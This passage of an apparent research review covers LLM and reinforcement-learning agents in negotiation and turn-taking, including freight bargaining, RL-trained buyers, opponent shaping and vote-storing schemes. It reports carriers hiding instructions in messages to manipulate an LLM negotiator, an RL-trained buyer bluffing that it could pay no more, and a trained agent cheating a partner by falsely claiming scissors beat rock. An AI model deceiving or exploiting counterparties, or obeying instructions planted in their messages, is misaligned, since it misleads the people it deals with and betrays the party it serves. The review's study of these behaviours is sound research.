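One remedy for weak or erratic bargaining is to stop the language model from setting prices. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* proposes a system in which a time-based concession formula chooses each offer and the model only turns it into a message. The carrier's messages never reach the formula, so a carrier cannot raise the price by hiding instructions in them.

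The system also prevents a broker from retracting an offer when a market price moves during the talks. Suppose a broker's lowest rate is $1,000, its target is $1,030, and after five of ten rounds it has offered $1,015. The target then jumps to $1,150. Because the range is wider, the system switches to a firmer schedule, on which the round-six offer would be $1,012, less than the broker has already offered. The broker instead skips to the schedule's round-seven offer of $1,025, the first that is at least $1,015, and continues with $1,049. If the target falls below the broker's last offer, the broker repeats that offer.

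The researchers compared this system's formula with a 20-billion-parameter model that set its own prices, in negotiations with simulated carriers. When the talks succeeded, the formula saved 69% of the broker's price range and the model saved 64%. The formula reached a deal in 64% of negotiations and the model in 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. If failed talks count as no savings, the two are almost equal, at 44% and 45%. The model did much better against carriers that barely changed their prices, reaching a deal in 33% of these negotiations compared with 4% for the formula.

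The model also retracted part of an offer 2.6 times per negotiation on average, while the formula never did, but the model's prompt did not include an instruction to avoid retractions. Adding one sentence might have prevented many of them. The loads were synthetic, and two of the three authors work for a freight broker. The test covered only price, so it does not show whether a formula could find trades such as fast delivery in exchange for the warranty. To find such trades, a formula would need an estimate of what each term is worth to the other side.

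### Simple rules and small models

Whether a fixed rule beats a language model depends on the rule and the model. Zhang and colleagues included a rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. It earned 39% of the available surplus, while GPT-4o-mini earned 19% and failed to reach almost half of the possible deals. The other 12 models earned between 52% and 69%.

In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters against purpose-built negotiating programs in a simulated freight market. Many shippers and carriers negotiated at once, and a matching procedure then paired them, so a carrier could agree on a price and still lose the shipper to a cheaper rival. The language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none.

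The first of those programs estimates what the other side will accept and calculates the offer with the highest expected value, and the second learned to imitate the first. A simple concession rule, by contrast, did poorly in the same market. As a carrier in a balanced market, it found a customer 93% of the time, but at prices averaging $46 below the reference rate. One of the language models, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, failed mainly because it ran on the researchers' single graphics card and often exceeded the 90-second time limit, so its result shows little about how well it bargains.

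### Training a model on its profit

Another remedy is to train a model on the results of its own negotiations. In reinforcement learning, a model plays many negotiations, and the training makes the choices that earned a high reward more likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer. Its reward for a deal was

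(budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost),

which is the buyer's share of the surplus when a deal is worthwhile. Failing to agree earned 0, and offering more than its budget earned −1.

The model first learned to open with very low offers, which soon became so low that the seller often refused and many talks ended in deadlock. The model then raised its opening offers somewhat and reached more deals. Later in training, it lowered them again, but about 90% of the possible deals still succeeded. Liu and colleagues attribute this to better persuasion, although the model may also have learned how much the particular seller it trained against would concede.

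Compared with its untrained version, the model improved for both sides in one respect, because it closed 92% of deals instead of 73%. A comparison with GPT-5.4 as the buyer gives a less favourable picture. Each row of the following table counts the surplus available in all negotiations as 100%. The last column is what remains of the completed deals after subtracting the buyer's gain:

| Seller | Buyer | Deals reached | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
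|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, as in training | GPT-5.4 | 92% | 40% | 52% |
| Qwen3 30B, as in training | Trained model | 92% | 77% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 91% | 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Trained model | 75% | 41% | 34% |

The trained buyer took a larger share of the same total against the seller from training. It also took a larger share against GPT-5.4, but it reduced the total, so the seller lost more than the buyer gained.

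The reward makes such results likely. A buyer's average reward is roughly its share of each deal multiplied by the proportion of talks that succeed. If it takes 50% of the surplus in every negotiation, it averages 0.50. If it takes 70% but reaches a deal in only three quarters of negotiations, it averages 0.525, while the seller's average falls from 0.50 to 0.225 and a quarter of the surplus is lost. The reward therefore encourages the buyer to cooperate only to the extent that it needs a deal to earn anything. If the reward were the product of the two sides' shares, an even split would earn the most, and the second strategy would score lower than the first.

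Nothing in the reward discourages bluffing either. In one negotiation, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 for an item listed at $70. It offered $10, then $25, then $30, and told the seller it could go no higher. The seller accepted $30. In a single negotiation with a stranger, the buyer faces no penalty for this false claim.

Bergemann and colleagues found that the training method can make a model concede too little or too much. They first trained two smaller Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, which raised both models' share of each deal. When the larger model sold to GPT-4.1, its share rose from 39% to 68%, but the proportion of possible deals it closed fell from 97% to 49%, so it gained less overall. Reinforcement learning then raised the closing rate to 99%, but the seller's share fell back to 40%. The reward gave a utility score of zero both for walking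 away and for accepting a deal at a loss, so the model had little reason to be selective.

A policy trained on isolated negotiations can also fail when it has competitors. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested a small neural network that had learned to bargain one-on-one, where holding out for a good price worked when its partner had no one else to turn to. As a carrier, it found a customer 62% of the time in a balanced market but only 16% when there were fewer shippers.

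### The user's part

In all of these experiments, the agents negotiated without a user who could watch the talks, answer questions or approve the final terms, so the results cannot show whether an agent would concede or bluff less with its user present. A user can also influence an agent beforehand through its instructions, and there is some evidence on this.

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the patience stated in the prompt affected the division of the surplus more than the buyer's demand, the order of proposals or the model's capability tier. These four factors together explained only 15% of the variation in the division, and stated patience accounted for 90% of that share. The agents knew each other's stated patience and had no reason to doubt it. In practice, a company that urgently needs a part could tell its agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time. If users could exaggerate their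 patience, both sides would have a reason to do so, and talks could take longer. Talks in the experiment already took longer when both agents were patient, averaging 3.4 rounds when both had a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 2.6 when the buyer's was 0.4.

Liang and Xu also describe an experiment by Imas and colleagues (2025), in which different people wrote the instructions for the same model. The results of the negotiations reflected and even amplified the differences between these people. An agent bargaining without its user present can therefore still reproduce much of how that user would have bargained.

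## Can learning agents discover turn-taking?

Language models are trained on text that includes many descriptions of people taking turns, but an agent that learns from scratch by reinforcement learning has only its own payoffs to learn from. In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, the agent keeps a table that estimates, for each action in each situation it can distinguish, the total discounted payoff from taking that action and playing well afterwards. After each round, the agent moves the estimate for the action it took a little towards the payoff it just received plus δ times its highest estimate for the situation it is now in. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random.

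### Why yielding looks like a mistake

Suppose two such agents fish the 98/42 spots and cannot tell one day from another. Tomorrow looks the same to them whatever they do today, so the two actions differ only in today's catch. The good spot brings the larger catch on any single day, so both agents learn to go there every day.

In the 10/7 game, the two learning agents are more likely to settle on one event. After enough evenings in which one insists and the other yields, the first agent's table assigns a higher value to insisting and the second's to yielding, and neither gains by trying anything else. Even a partner that alternates cannot teach such an agent to take turns. If the partner insists every second evening, the agent averages 5 by always insisting and 3.5 by always yielding. It therefore learns to insist every time, which is also how GPT-4 played against its scripted partner.

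An agent that remembers the previous round can learn to yield today for a better result tomorrow, but only if yielding actually leads to one. Ignoring discounting, yielding must raise the probability that the partner yields tomorrow by at least 1/7 in the 98/42 game and 2/3 in the 120/20 game, the same figures as the thresholds for δ. Once the partner has learned to insist, it goes to the poor spot only when it experiments at random, regardless of what happened the day before. Yielding then doesn't make the partner more likely to yield, so the agent correctly learns to avoid it, and the partner does the same for the same reason.

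### Remembering whose turn it is

When two players change places every round, each needs to remember only who got the better payoff in the last round. Longer turns require more memory. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for learning agents, includes a repeated Battle of the Sexes with one partner that switches every round and another that makes each choice three times before switching. An agent that remembers only the last round cannot tell when the second partner is about to switch. With payoffs of 10 and 7, it does best by assuming that the partner will repeat its last choice. It is then right two thirds of the time and earns about 5.7 per round. If it remembered the partner's last three choices, it could earn 8.5.

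In a larger group, knowing who won last is still enough to take turns if everyone follows the same order, such as agent 4 always going after agent 3. Without an agreed order, each agent also has to know who has already had a turn in the current cycle.

### Equal totals without rotation

Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, tested whether Q-learning agents would take turns at a single prize. They first needed a way to recognise turn-taking, because the usual fairness measures compare only totals. The following schedules for Ann and Bob in the 10/7 game show the problem:

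| Ann's payoffs | Bob's payoffs | Total for each | Alternation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 10, 7, 10, 7, 10, 7 | 7, 10, 7, 10, 7, 10, 7, 10 | 68 | 1.00 |
| 10, 10, 7, 7, 10, 10, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 10, 10, 7, 7, 10, 10 | 68 | 0.57 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 68 | 0.36 |

In the last schedule, Ann takes every good turn in the first half of the game. If the game had ended after four rounds, Bob would have had none. A measure based on totals gives all three schedules the same perfect score.

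Papadopoulos and colleagues propose six alternation measures, all of which look at short stretches of play. With n players, they examine every run of n consecutive rounds, including overlapping ones, and average the results. The main measure, used in the table, gives each run a score of

(number of different winners / total number of wins)² × tie factor.

The tie factor is 1 if every round in the run has a single winner and 0 if all the players reach the prize together in every round. Ann and Bob's eight rounds contain seven overlapping pairs of consecutive rounds. A pair scores 1 if each person wins once, and (1/2)², or 0.25, if the same person wins twice. In the last schedule, only rounds four and five have different winners, so the average is (1 + 6 × 0.25)/7, or 0.36.

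The measure penalizes some fair ways of taking turns. Over a long game, two players who switch places every two rounds score 0.625, the same as if they tossed a coin for each good turn. If one player gets two good turns for every one the other gets, the score falls to 0.75, even when unequal stakes make that division fair. Players can therefore score well below 1 while following a system.

### Bear cubs and a jar of honey

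In the game that Papadopoulos and colleagues designed, bear cubs start two steps from a jar of honey. At each step, every cub either moves forward or waits, and the contest ends as soon as any cub arrives. A cub that arrives alone earns 100. If several but not all of the cubs arrive together, each of them earns a small fixed amount, which is 100/n in one version. Cubs left behind earn nothing, and if all the cubs arrive together, none of them earns anything.

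Some of the Q-learning agents saw only everyone's positions, while others also saw who had won the previous contest. The table gives the main alternation score after training, with the score of players who move at random for comparison:

| Agents | Training contests | Random players | Learners that see the last winner | Learners that see only positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.486 | 0.322 | nearly the same |
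| 3 | 4,721 | 0.359 | 0.142 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 31,839 | 0.243 | 0.062 | nearly the same |
| 8 | 174,583 | 0.147 | 0.047 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 385,281 | 0.111 | 0.048 | about 0.016 |

The learners alternated less than random players in every case. The ten agents that saw the last winner scored about as well as a group in which two agents alternate perfectly and the other eight never win.

Fairness measures often gave the opposite impression. One common measure divides the lowest total reward by the highest, and the five learners with memory scored 0.96 on it. Scores usually stayed above 0.9, although one version with three agents scored 0.64. Random players also score well on such measures, because luck evens out over thousands of contests. As the researchers calculated it, the measure also leaves out any agent that earned nothing, so excluding an agent completely does not lower the score.

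Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the learners concentrated access to the jar more than chance would. But collisions must also have been common. Another of their measures multiplies the number of contests with a single winner by the number of different agents that reached the jar, and divides by n². If one of three agents won every contest alone, the group would score 0.33. The three learners with memory scored 0.20, so at least 39% of their contests must have ended in a tie or without a winner, compared with 32% for random players.

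The alternation scores rose early in training, while the agents were still experimenting, and fell as they settled into fixed habits. This fits the argument about delayed rewards, since an agent that lets another win gets nothing until its own turn. Replacing the table with a neural network did not help, and the network scored 0.126 with three agents.

The agents that saw only positions could not rotate once they stopped learning and experimenting. Every contest starts from the same positions, so fixed behavior produces the same result each time. The researchers write that both kinds of agent could represent a rotation, but this seems true only of those that saw the last winner.

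Short training may partly explain the result for two agents. In *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019), pairs of Q-learners playing a similar game with simultaneous choices always reached turn-taking if the discount factor was above 0.995, the learning rate was below 0.5 and they played more than 100,000 rounds. Papadopoulos and colleagues met the first two conditions but gave their pairs only 1,000 contests. Their game is also harder, because the player who yields gets nothing. People needed only about 25 rounds, so even successful Q-learners were thousands of times slower. Loss-averse agents learned considerably faster.

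### Judging a choice by what follows

Helbing and colleagues wrote a learning rule to explain how people discovered alternation in the freeway game. Each agent has a fixed response to each situation, defined by the road it just took and how many drivers were on the freeway. When a situation comes up again, the agent works out its average payoff since that situation last occurred. If this is lower than its average over the last two rounds, it reverses its response.

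For example, suppose an agent has the freeway to itself, earns 300 and stays there. Its partner comes back, both earn nothing for three rounds, and then the agent is alone on the freeway again. Since it last had the freeway to itself, it has averaged 75 per round, which is less than its average of 150 over the last two rounds. It therefore changes its response and moves to the side road, which gives the partner a turn. If the partner then gives the freeway back, both average 100 from one good turn to the next. This equals their average over the last two rounds, so they have no reason to change again.

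Under the rule, an agent judges staying on the freeway by the collisions that follow as well as by the payoff of 300. The rule requires no assumptions about how the partner thinks or learns, but the partner must experiment too. Agents experiment by reversing their responses at random, up to a quarter of the time when they are doing badly, and stop when they reach the best possible average. In the simulations, agents that began by always taking the freeway came to alternate within a few hundred rounds, much as people had, but no cooperation emerged without these experiments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same rule led to steady cooperation when the temptation to defect was 100 and to alternation when it was 500.

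Agents can also learn to alternate by planning. In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, two copies of the agent AIξ learned to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes. AIξ predicts its partner's moves from the history of play and plans several rounds ahead. This approach assumes that the partner's past behaviour helps predict how it will respond.

### Calculating a schedule in advance

If both players know the game, they can compute a turn-taking schedule instead of discovering it by trial and error. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012) gives an algorithm that computes a fair schedule and the threats that enforce it. The algorithm also handles games in which each round consists of many moves, such as a game where two robots cross a room.

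The algorithm first calculates the payoff each player can guarantee itself against a partner trying to minimise it, and uses these payoffs as the disagreement point. In the 10/7 game, a player can guarantee about 4.1 by insisting with probability 7/17. The algorithm then looks for the egalitarian point, the efficient outcome that makes the smaller of the two players' gains as large as possible. It does this by treating the players as a single decision-maker who maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs, and adjusting the weights step by step. If no single plan gives equal gains, it finds one plan that favours player 1 and another that favours player 2, then mixes them in the proportion that makes the gains equal. In the 10/7 game, the two plans are the ballet and the football match, and using each half the time gives both players 8.5.

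The players need not use the two plans equally often. In one of the test games, two players move around a grid from unequal starting positions, and each can guarantee itself a payoff of 0. One plan gives player 1 32.1 and player 2 42.1, and the other gives player 1 85 and player 2 −10. If they use the second plan in about one round out of ten, both average 37.2. Player 2 accepts a loss in those rounds because player 1 would otherwise switch to the strategy that holds player 2 down to 0.

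This method works only for two players, who must both know the rules and each other's payoffs, follow the same computed plan, and care only about their average payoff over an endless game. Under these conditions, it approximates an equilibrium to any desired accuracy, and the computing time stays manageable as the game grows.

### Influencing how the partner learns

An agent that knows its partner is learning can act so that the partner learns to cooperate, even if it doesn't know the partner's plans. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method for this, called LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

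Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine the two agents' strategies, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) agent 1's expected payoff. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the partner would stay the same. A LOLA agent instead increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the next step that the partner will take to improve its own payoff. This step depends on θ₁. If agent 1 goes to the poor fishing spot only after the partner has done so, for example, the partner's own learning pushes it towards yielding. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. They used this copying for steady cooperation, not for alternation.

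LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner about to take one learning step. The agent also needs to know the partner's strategy, but *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that it can estimate this from the partner's behaviour. The assumption about how the partner learns is wrong if the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other's learning without accounting for the other doing the same.

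Other methods treat the partner's whole course of learning as one long game. The agent then doesn't need to know the partner's learning rule, but the partner has to adapt quickly while the agent changes slowly. Agents can also use their influence over a partner's learning selfishly. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents trained with such a method learned to steer their partners into outcomes that the agents could exploit.

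Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a simple change in ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than its average prospects in that situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage in the current round, A₁, with

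A₁ + βδ × (discounted sum of agent 1's past advantages) × A₂,

where A₂ is the partner's advantage in the current round and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose yielding has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +3 for the partner, with β = 1 and δ = 0.9. If agent 1's past advantages add up to +2, the result is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 3, or 4.4, so training makes yielding more likely. If they add up to −2, the result is −6.4, and training makes yielding less likely. The agent thus learns to help a partner when things have been going well and to stop when they have not.

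The derivation assumes that the partner tries to maximise its own payoff and is much more likely to choose actions it expects to yield high payoffs. Training also requires the partner's advantages, so the developer has to know both sides' payoffs. The finished agent doesn't need this information.

### Giving way to whoever gains more

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used Advantage Alignment to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. In one of their games, two agents divide ten coins each round. A private hand of rock, paper or scissors decides who values each coin at 10 and who at 1. The agents exchange messages, then each asks for a number of coins. If both ask for all ten, they get five each and average 27.5 points. If the agent with the low value asks for none, the other gets 100 points and the average is 50.

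The table gives average points per round for three kinds of training. A greedy agent is one that learned to maximise only its own payoff:

| What training rewarded | With a partner trained the same way | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

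Agents trained on the sum of the payoffs earned the most together but were easy to exploit. Those trained with Advantage Alignment earned less together but lost little to greedy partners. A new agent trained against a fixed copy of an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because that was the most profitable response. An agent trained against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly, learned to cheat it, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock.

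This is close to turn-taking, since each agent gives way now and benefits when the hands favour it later. But the hands determine whose turn it is in each round, so the agents never have to agree on an order or keep track of it. The results were also unstable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and three attempts to train a different model with the same settings all failed.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents without any special learning rule. The agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, half of them against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. They weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out and adapt during the match. This let a partner pressure them by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. When both agents learned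 to apply such pressure, they eventually cooperated. Agents that knew from the start whom they were facing, or that trained only with another learner, always defected.

The method assumes that the partner adapts to what happens during a match, but it doesn't assume a particular learning rule. Its goal was again steady cooperation, whereas alternation would also require the agents to settle who goes first.

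### More than two learners

Larger groups are much less likely to find a rotation by accident. Helbing and colleagues extend their formula for the expected wait to N drivers, half of whom should be on each road:

T = 2ᴺ × ((N/2)!)² / N! × 1/(r₁r₂…r_N),

where r₁ to r_N are again the shares of rounds in which each driver changes roads. If every driver does so in 20% of rounds, the wait grows from 50 rounds with two drivers to almost 1,700 with four. Retaliation is harder too, because a driver who crowds the freeway to punish one person hurts everyone on it.

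Advantage Alignment has a similar weakness. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a version for larger groups that adds a term for each other agent. The agent's own past advantages enter every term in the same way, so after one partner exploits it, the rule also pushes it to stop helping the others. The method can still help groups show restraint. Duque and colleagues trained an agent with it, then tested five copies alongside two greedy agents in an orchard where apple bushes die if overpicked. Their best agent scored 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the next best method.

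The clearest case of rotation among several learners comes from a game about sharing a chore. In Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, five agents earn points by picking apples, which grow only if someone keeps a nearby river clean. Nobody can pick and clean at the same time, so cleaning is the bad turn. Agents that care only about apples usually fail at this game. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave their agents a concern for reputation, by subtracting

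α × (shortfall below the group's average cleaning) + β × (excess above it)

from each agent's reward. With α around 2.7 and β around 0.18, doing too little cost an agent about 15 times as much as doing too much.

The agents could remember earlier events, and they took turns at the river much more when they could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned than when the others were anonymous. Groups that rotated more also earned more. The same was true of 120 people who played the game. The agents were not directly rewarded for taking turns, and they could instead have divided the river into territories. Hughes and colleagues suggest that rotation is easier to learn because when one cleaner leaves, the apples will reliably soon stop growing unless someone else takes over. Five agents wandering at random almost never stay in five separate territories long enough to learn that this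 works.

The method assumes each agent can identify the others and observe their contributions. The designers also chose cleaning in advance as the contribution that counted, so the agents had to discover how to share the work but not that they should share it.

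## What keeps an exchange of concessions fair when stakes differ or a partner may cheat?

Strict alternation suits the fishermen because the good spot is worth the same every day. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob face two decisions, and whoever loses a decision gets nothing from it. Winning the first is worth 8 to Ann and 2 to Bob, and winning the second is worth 2 to Ann and 8 to Bob. If they take turns, their totals are equal in either order, but each gets 8 if Ann wins the first decision and only 2 if Bob does.

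Tossing a coin for the first turn gives each player 5 on average. To do better, they need to know who cares more about which decision. If each knows only their own stakes, asking doesn't help, because Bob can say that the first decision is worth 8 to him too. Once both always claim 8, the claims carry no information, and the players are back to tossing a coin.

### A budget of claims

Ann and Bob can solve this by letting each person call only one of the two decisions important. Ann then has no reason to waste her claim on the decision worth 2. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) develops this idea into a general method.

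In the simplest example, two people choose between two options. Each person's stake in the choice is either 1 or 2, with equal odds, and they prefer the same option half the time. If they vote and toss a coin when they disagree, each gets their way 3/4 of the time, however much they care. Letting the person who cares more win would be better, because each would then get their way in 7/8 of the decisions where their stake is 2 and 5/8 of those where it is 1. But in a single decision, both people would claim to care a lot.

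Now suppose they face many such decisions and each person must label exactly half of them as important. Someone who swaps the labels on an important decision and a minor one raises the chance of winning the minor one by 1/4 and lowers the chance of winning the important one by the same amount. On average, that person gains 0.25 on the minor decision and loses 0.5 on the important one, so labeling honestly is better.

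The budget sometimes forces people to mislabel a decision. With two decisions, there is a 50% chance that both or neither are important to a given person. With 100, a person has to mislabel about four on average. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of linked decisions grows, the results approach those of the best rule, without payments. Someone who is as honest as the budget allows also gets nearly the intended payoff whatever the others do. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the published version but confirmed the theorem.

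The method also works for haggling over prices, where private values can prevent worthwhile trades. If a buyer and a seller have many sales to settle, and the seller's five possible costs are equally likely, a rule can limit the seller to naming the highest cost in one sale out of five. The two can then make nearly all the worthwhile trades. *A note on linked bargaining* refines the method so that the remaining loss shrinks exponentially with the number of sales.

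This assumes that the stakes in different decisions are independent and that everyone knows how often each person will have high stakes. If Ann has high stakes more often than Bob, equal budgets give her too little. If they negotiate the size of the budgets instead, both then have a reason to exaggerate their stakes.

Jackson and Sonnenschein also recount McAfee's 1992 result that people dividing many objects can come close to the best allocation by taking turns to choose. This small change from ordinary alternation solves the opening example, because whoever chooses first takes the decision worth 8 and leaves the other to the partner. However, both decisions must be available at the same time.

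### Saving a vote for later

People often have to settle one decision before they know how much the next will matter. For such cases, Casella (2005) proposed in *Storable votes* that each member of a committee, such as the European Central Bank's Governing Council, receive one vote per meeting and either use it or save it. If Ann uses her vote on the first decision and Bob saves his, Ann wins the first and Bob wins the second with two votes against her one. Each gets 8, and neither needed to know the other's stakes.

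Casella works out the case of two voters and two meetings. If each decision's importance to a voter is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and voters don't discount the second meeting, each should use the first vote rather than store it when the decision's importance is at least 0.5, the average. Weighted by importance, voters then get their way 78% of the time, compared with 75% under ordinary voting. A rule that always favoured whoever cared more would reach 83%, so storing votes achieves a bit more than a third of the possible improvement.

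The voters don't have to calculate the threshold exactly. Without discounting, a voter gains from any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, whatever threshold the other uses. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) found that people cast more votes when they cared more. They did not follow the equilibrium strategy, but still came very close to the predicted efficiency. Casella proves that the scheme always helps two voters, but there are counterexamples with larger committees.

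### Keeping track of favours

Most people keep a rough account of who has done what for whom, rather than a formal budget. Gal and Pfeffer (2007), in *Modeling Reciprocal Behavior in Human Bilateral Negotiation*, turned this account into a running score called merit. After each round, a player's merit rises if the player gave the partner more than the Nash bargaining solution would have, and falls if less. For example, when the partner could have received anything from 0 to 100, a player who gave 70 where the Nash solution would have given 50 gains 0.2 in merit.

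Gal and Pfeffer had ten people play 287 games in which pairs exchanged coloured chips to cross a board, taking turns to make the offer. Players who received a generous offer tended to make one in the next round. Two generous people playing together would produce the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence that receiving a generous offer led players to make one. But a model that included merit and expected future rewards predicted people's choices better than models without them.

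The merit score depends on each player seeing what the other gains, as the players could in this game. When stakes are private, Ann can claim she gave up 8 by conceding when she gave up only 2. Counting favours instead of valuing them removes the incentive to exaggerate, since each favour then earns one in return whatever she says. But someone who owes many favours may leave rather than return them, so the parties need a limit on how many favours anyone can owe. Casella's voters cannot borrow future votes at all, partly because of the problems that would arise if a member ran out of votes.

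### Promising something in the next negotiation

A negotiator can also promise something specific in the next deal in return for a concession now. Ramchurn, Sierra and colleagues (2007), in *Negotiating using rewards*, give the example of a buyer who wants a red car and a seller who offers at least 10% off next year's servicing if the buyer takes a blue one at the asking price. The buyer could also ask for the discount as a condition of accepting the blue car. If one side cares more about the future than the other, it can concede now in return for better terms later, and both may gain.

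Ramchurn and colleagues tested such promises in simulations. Pairs of agents negotiated twice over four issues, two of which mattered more to one agent and two to the other. The second negotiation took place only if the first succeeded. A promise narrowed the range of terms that an agent could demand in the second negotiation. There were 80 agents in each group:

| Agents | Offers per agreement | Success rate | Joint utility per agreement | Joint utility, counting failures as 0 |
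|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tactics, no promises | 547 | 87% | 1.84 | 1.60 |
| Standard tactics with promises | 58 | 99% | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| Tactic designed around promises | 26 | 100% | 2.02 | 2.02 |

Much of the reported 26% improvement in the utility of deals, from 1.60 to 2.02, comes from reaching more agreements. Among completed deals, the gain is about 10%. Promises account for only part of the improvement, because the specially designed tactic also looks for offers that give the other side more of what it values. Adding promises to the standard tactics raised the utility of completed deals by just 3%, although it prevented nearly all the failures and cut the number of offers by almost 90%.

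The simulations assume that agents keep their promises, which the protocol records so that an outside institution can check them. The results therefore show how useful promises are when they are reliable. Promises were less useful when the second negotiation was further away. Agents then made more of their deals without promises and needed more offers.

### How a long future can delay agreement

If nobody enforces promises, the parties need a long enough future together to make keeping them worthwhile. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that the same long future gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms.

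In Fearon's model, two states prefer different deals, and each holds out until one gives way. They then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which either can cheat on the deal and profit until the other notices. If the states care more about the future, they can keep cooperating even when cheating takes longer to detect. But they also have more reason to hold out for the deal they prefer, because its later benefits matter more to them and they lose less by waiting another month for it.

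Let x and y be what state 1 gets per year from its preferred deal and from the other one, with state 2 getting 1 − x and 1 − y. Let c₁ and c₂ be what each year without a deal costs the two states, and r the rate at which they discount the future. If the states do not settle at once, the average delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

In Fearon's example, the preferred deal is worth 1 a year to each state, the other deal is worth 0, and having no deal costs each state 5. The formula gives these results:

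| Discount rate | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 2 years | 39% |
| 1% | 10 years | 10% |

Halving the discount rate thus doubles the average delay, and it also doubles how long cheating can go unnoticed before the deal becomes unenforceable.

Patient states wait longer for a deal, but they don't lose more by waiting because each day of delay matters less to them. In this equilibrium, each state's expected payoff is only what it would get by conceding on the first day, whatever the discount rate. In the example, the states always lose one eleventh of what they could have gained by tossing a coin for the deal at the start. People who live with an arms race or a trade war in the meantime may still consider the longer delay a larger loss.

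Turn-taking largely avoids the problem. In Fearon's model, the winner keeps the better terms permanently, so the prize grows without limit as the states become more patient. If the states alternated the better terms each year, the winner of the opening contest would gain only about half of one year's difference between the better and worse terms. This is why patience shortens the opening contest in Lau and Mui's model. Similarly, Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the benefits of cooperation will last only a short time, as when central banks act together to steady a currency.

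Fearon acknowledges that real negotiators can usually propose compromises between the two deals. Models that allow such compromises usually predict immediate agreement when the negotiators know each other's preferences. When they don't, some models predict that greater patience lengthens the delay and others that it shortens it. Case studies of economic and arms negotiations suggest that disputes over terms are often a bigger obstacle than fear of cheating. But studies of serious negotiations will tend to miss cases where enforcement was the problem, because states have little reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to collapse.

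Fair terms also have a practical advantage in the model, because a state that gets little from a deal has less to lose by cheating on it. Suppose that a state gains 2 a year by cheating until the other state notices, and that each state loses 1 if there is no deal. An even split then survives detection delays about 50% longer than a 90–10 split can.

### What to do about a skipped turn

Suppose Bob is due at the poor fishing spot on Tuesday but turns up at the good one. He may have lost track of the days, he may be cheating, or he may think Monday didn't count as his good turn because a storm kept the fish away.

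Ann could respond by copying him, but then even an innocent mistake does lasting harm. If each fisherman does what the other did the day before, both go to the good spot on Wednesday because both were there on Tuesday, and they keep crowding it every day after that. *The Early Christian Strategy*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the same danger for tit-for-tat players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more forgiving version, a player occasionally cooperates again to see whether the other follows.

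In the 98/42 game, each man gets 49 when both are at the good spot, so Bob gains 7 by skipping his bad turn and the pair loses 42 that day. What happens next depends on the response. The following figures assume δ = 0.9 and count all later effects at their discounted value:

| Response to a skipped turn | Loss to the pair from one accident | Effect on Bob if he skips on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the schedule as if he had yielded | 42 | Gains 7 |
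| His bad turn remains due until he takes it | 42 | Loses about 20 |
| Return to the opening contest | About 100 | Loses about 35 |
| Crowd the good spot forever | 420 | Loses about 195 |

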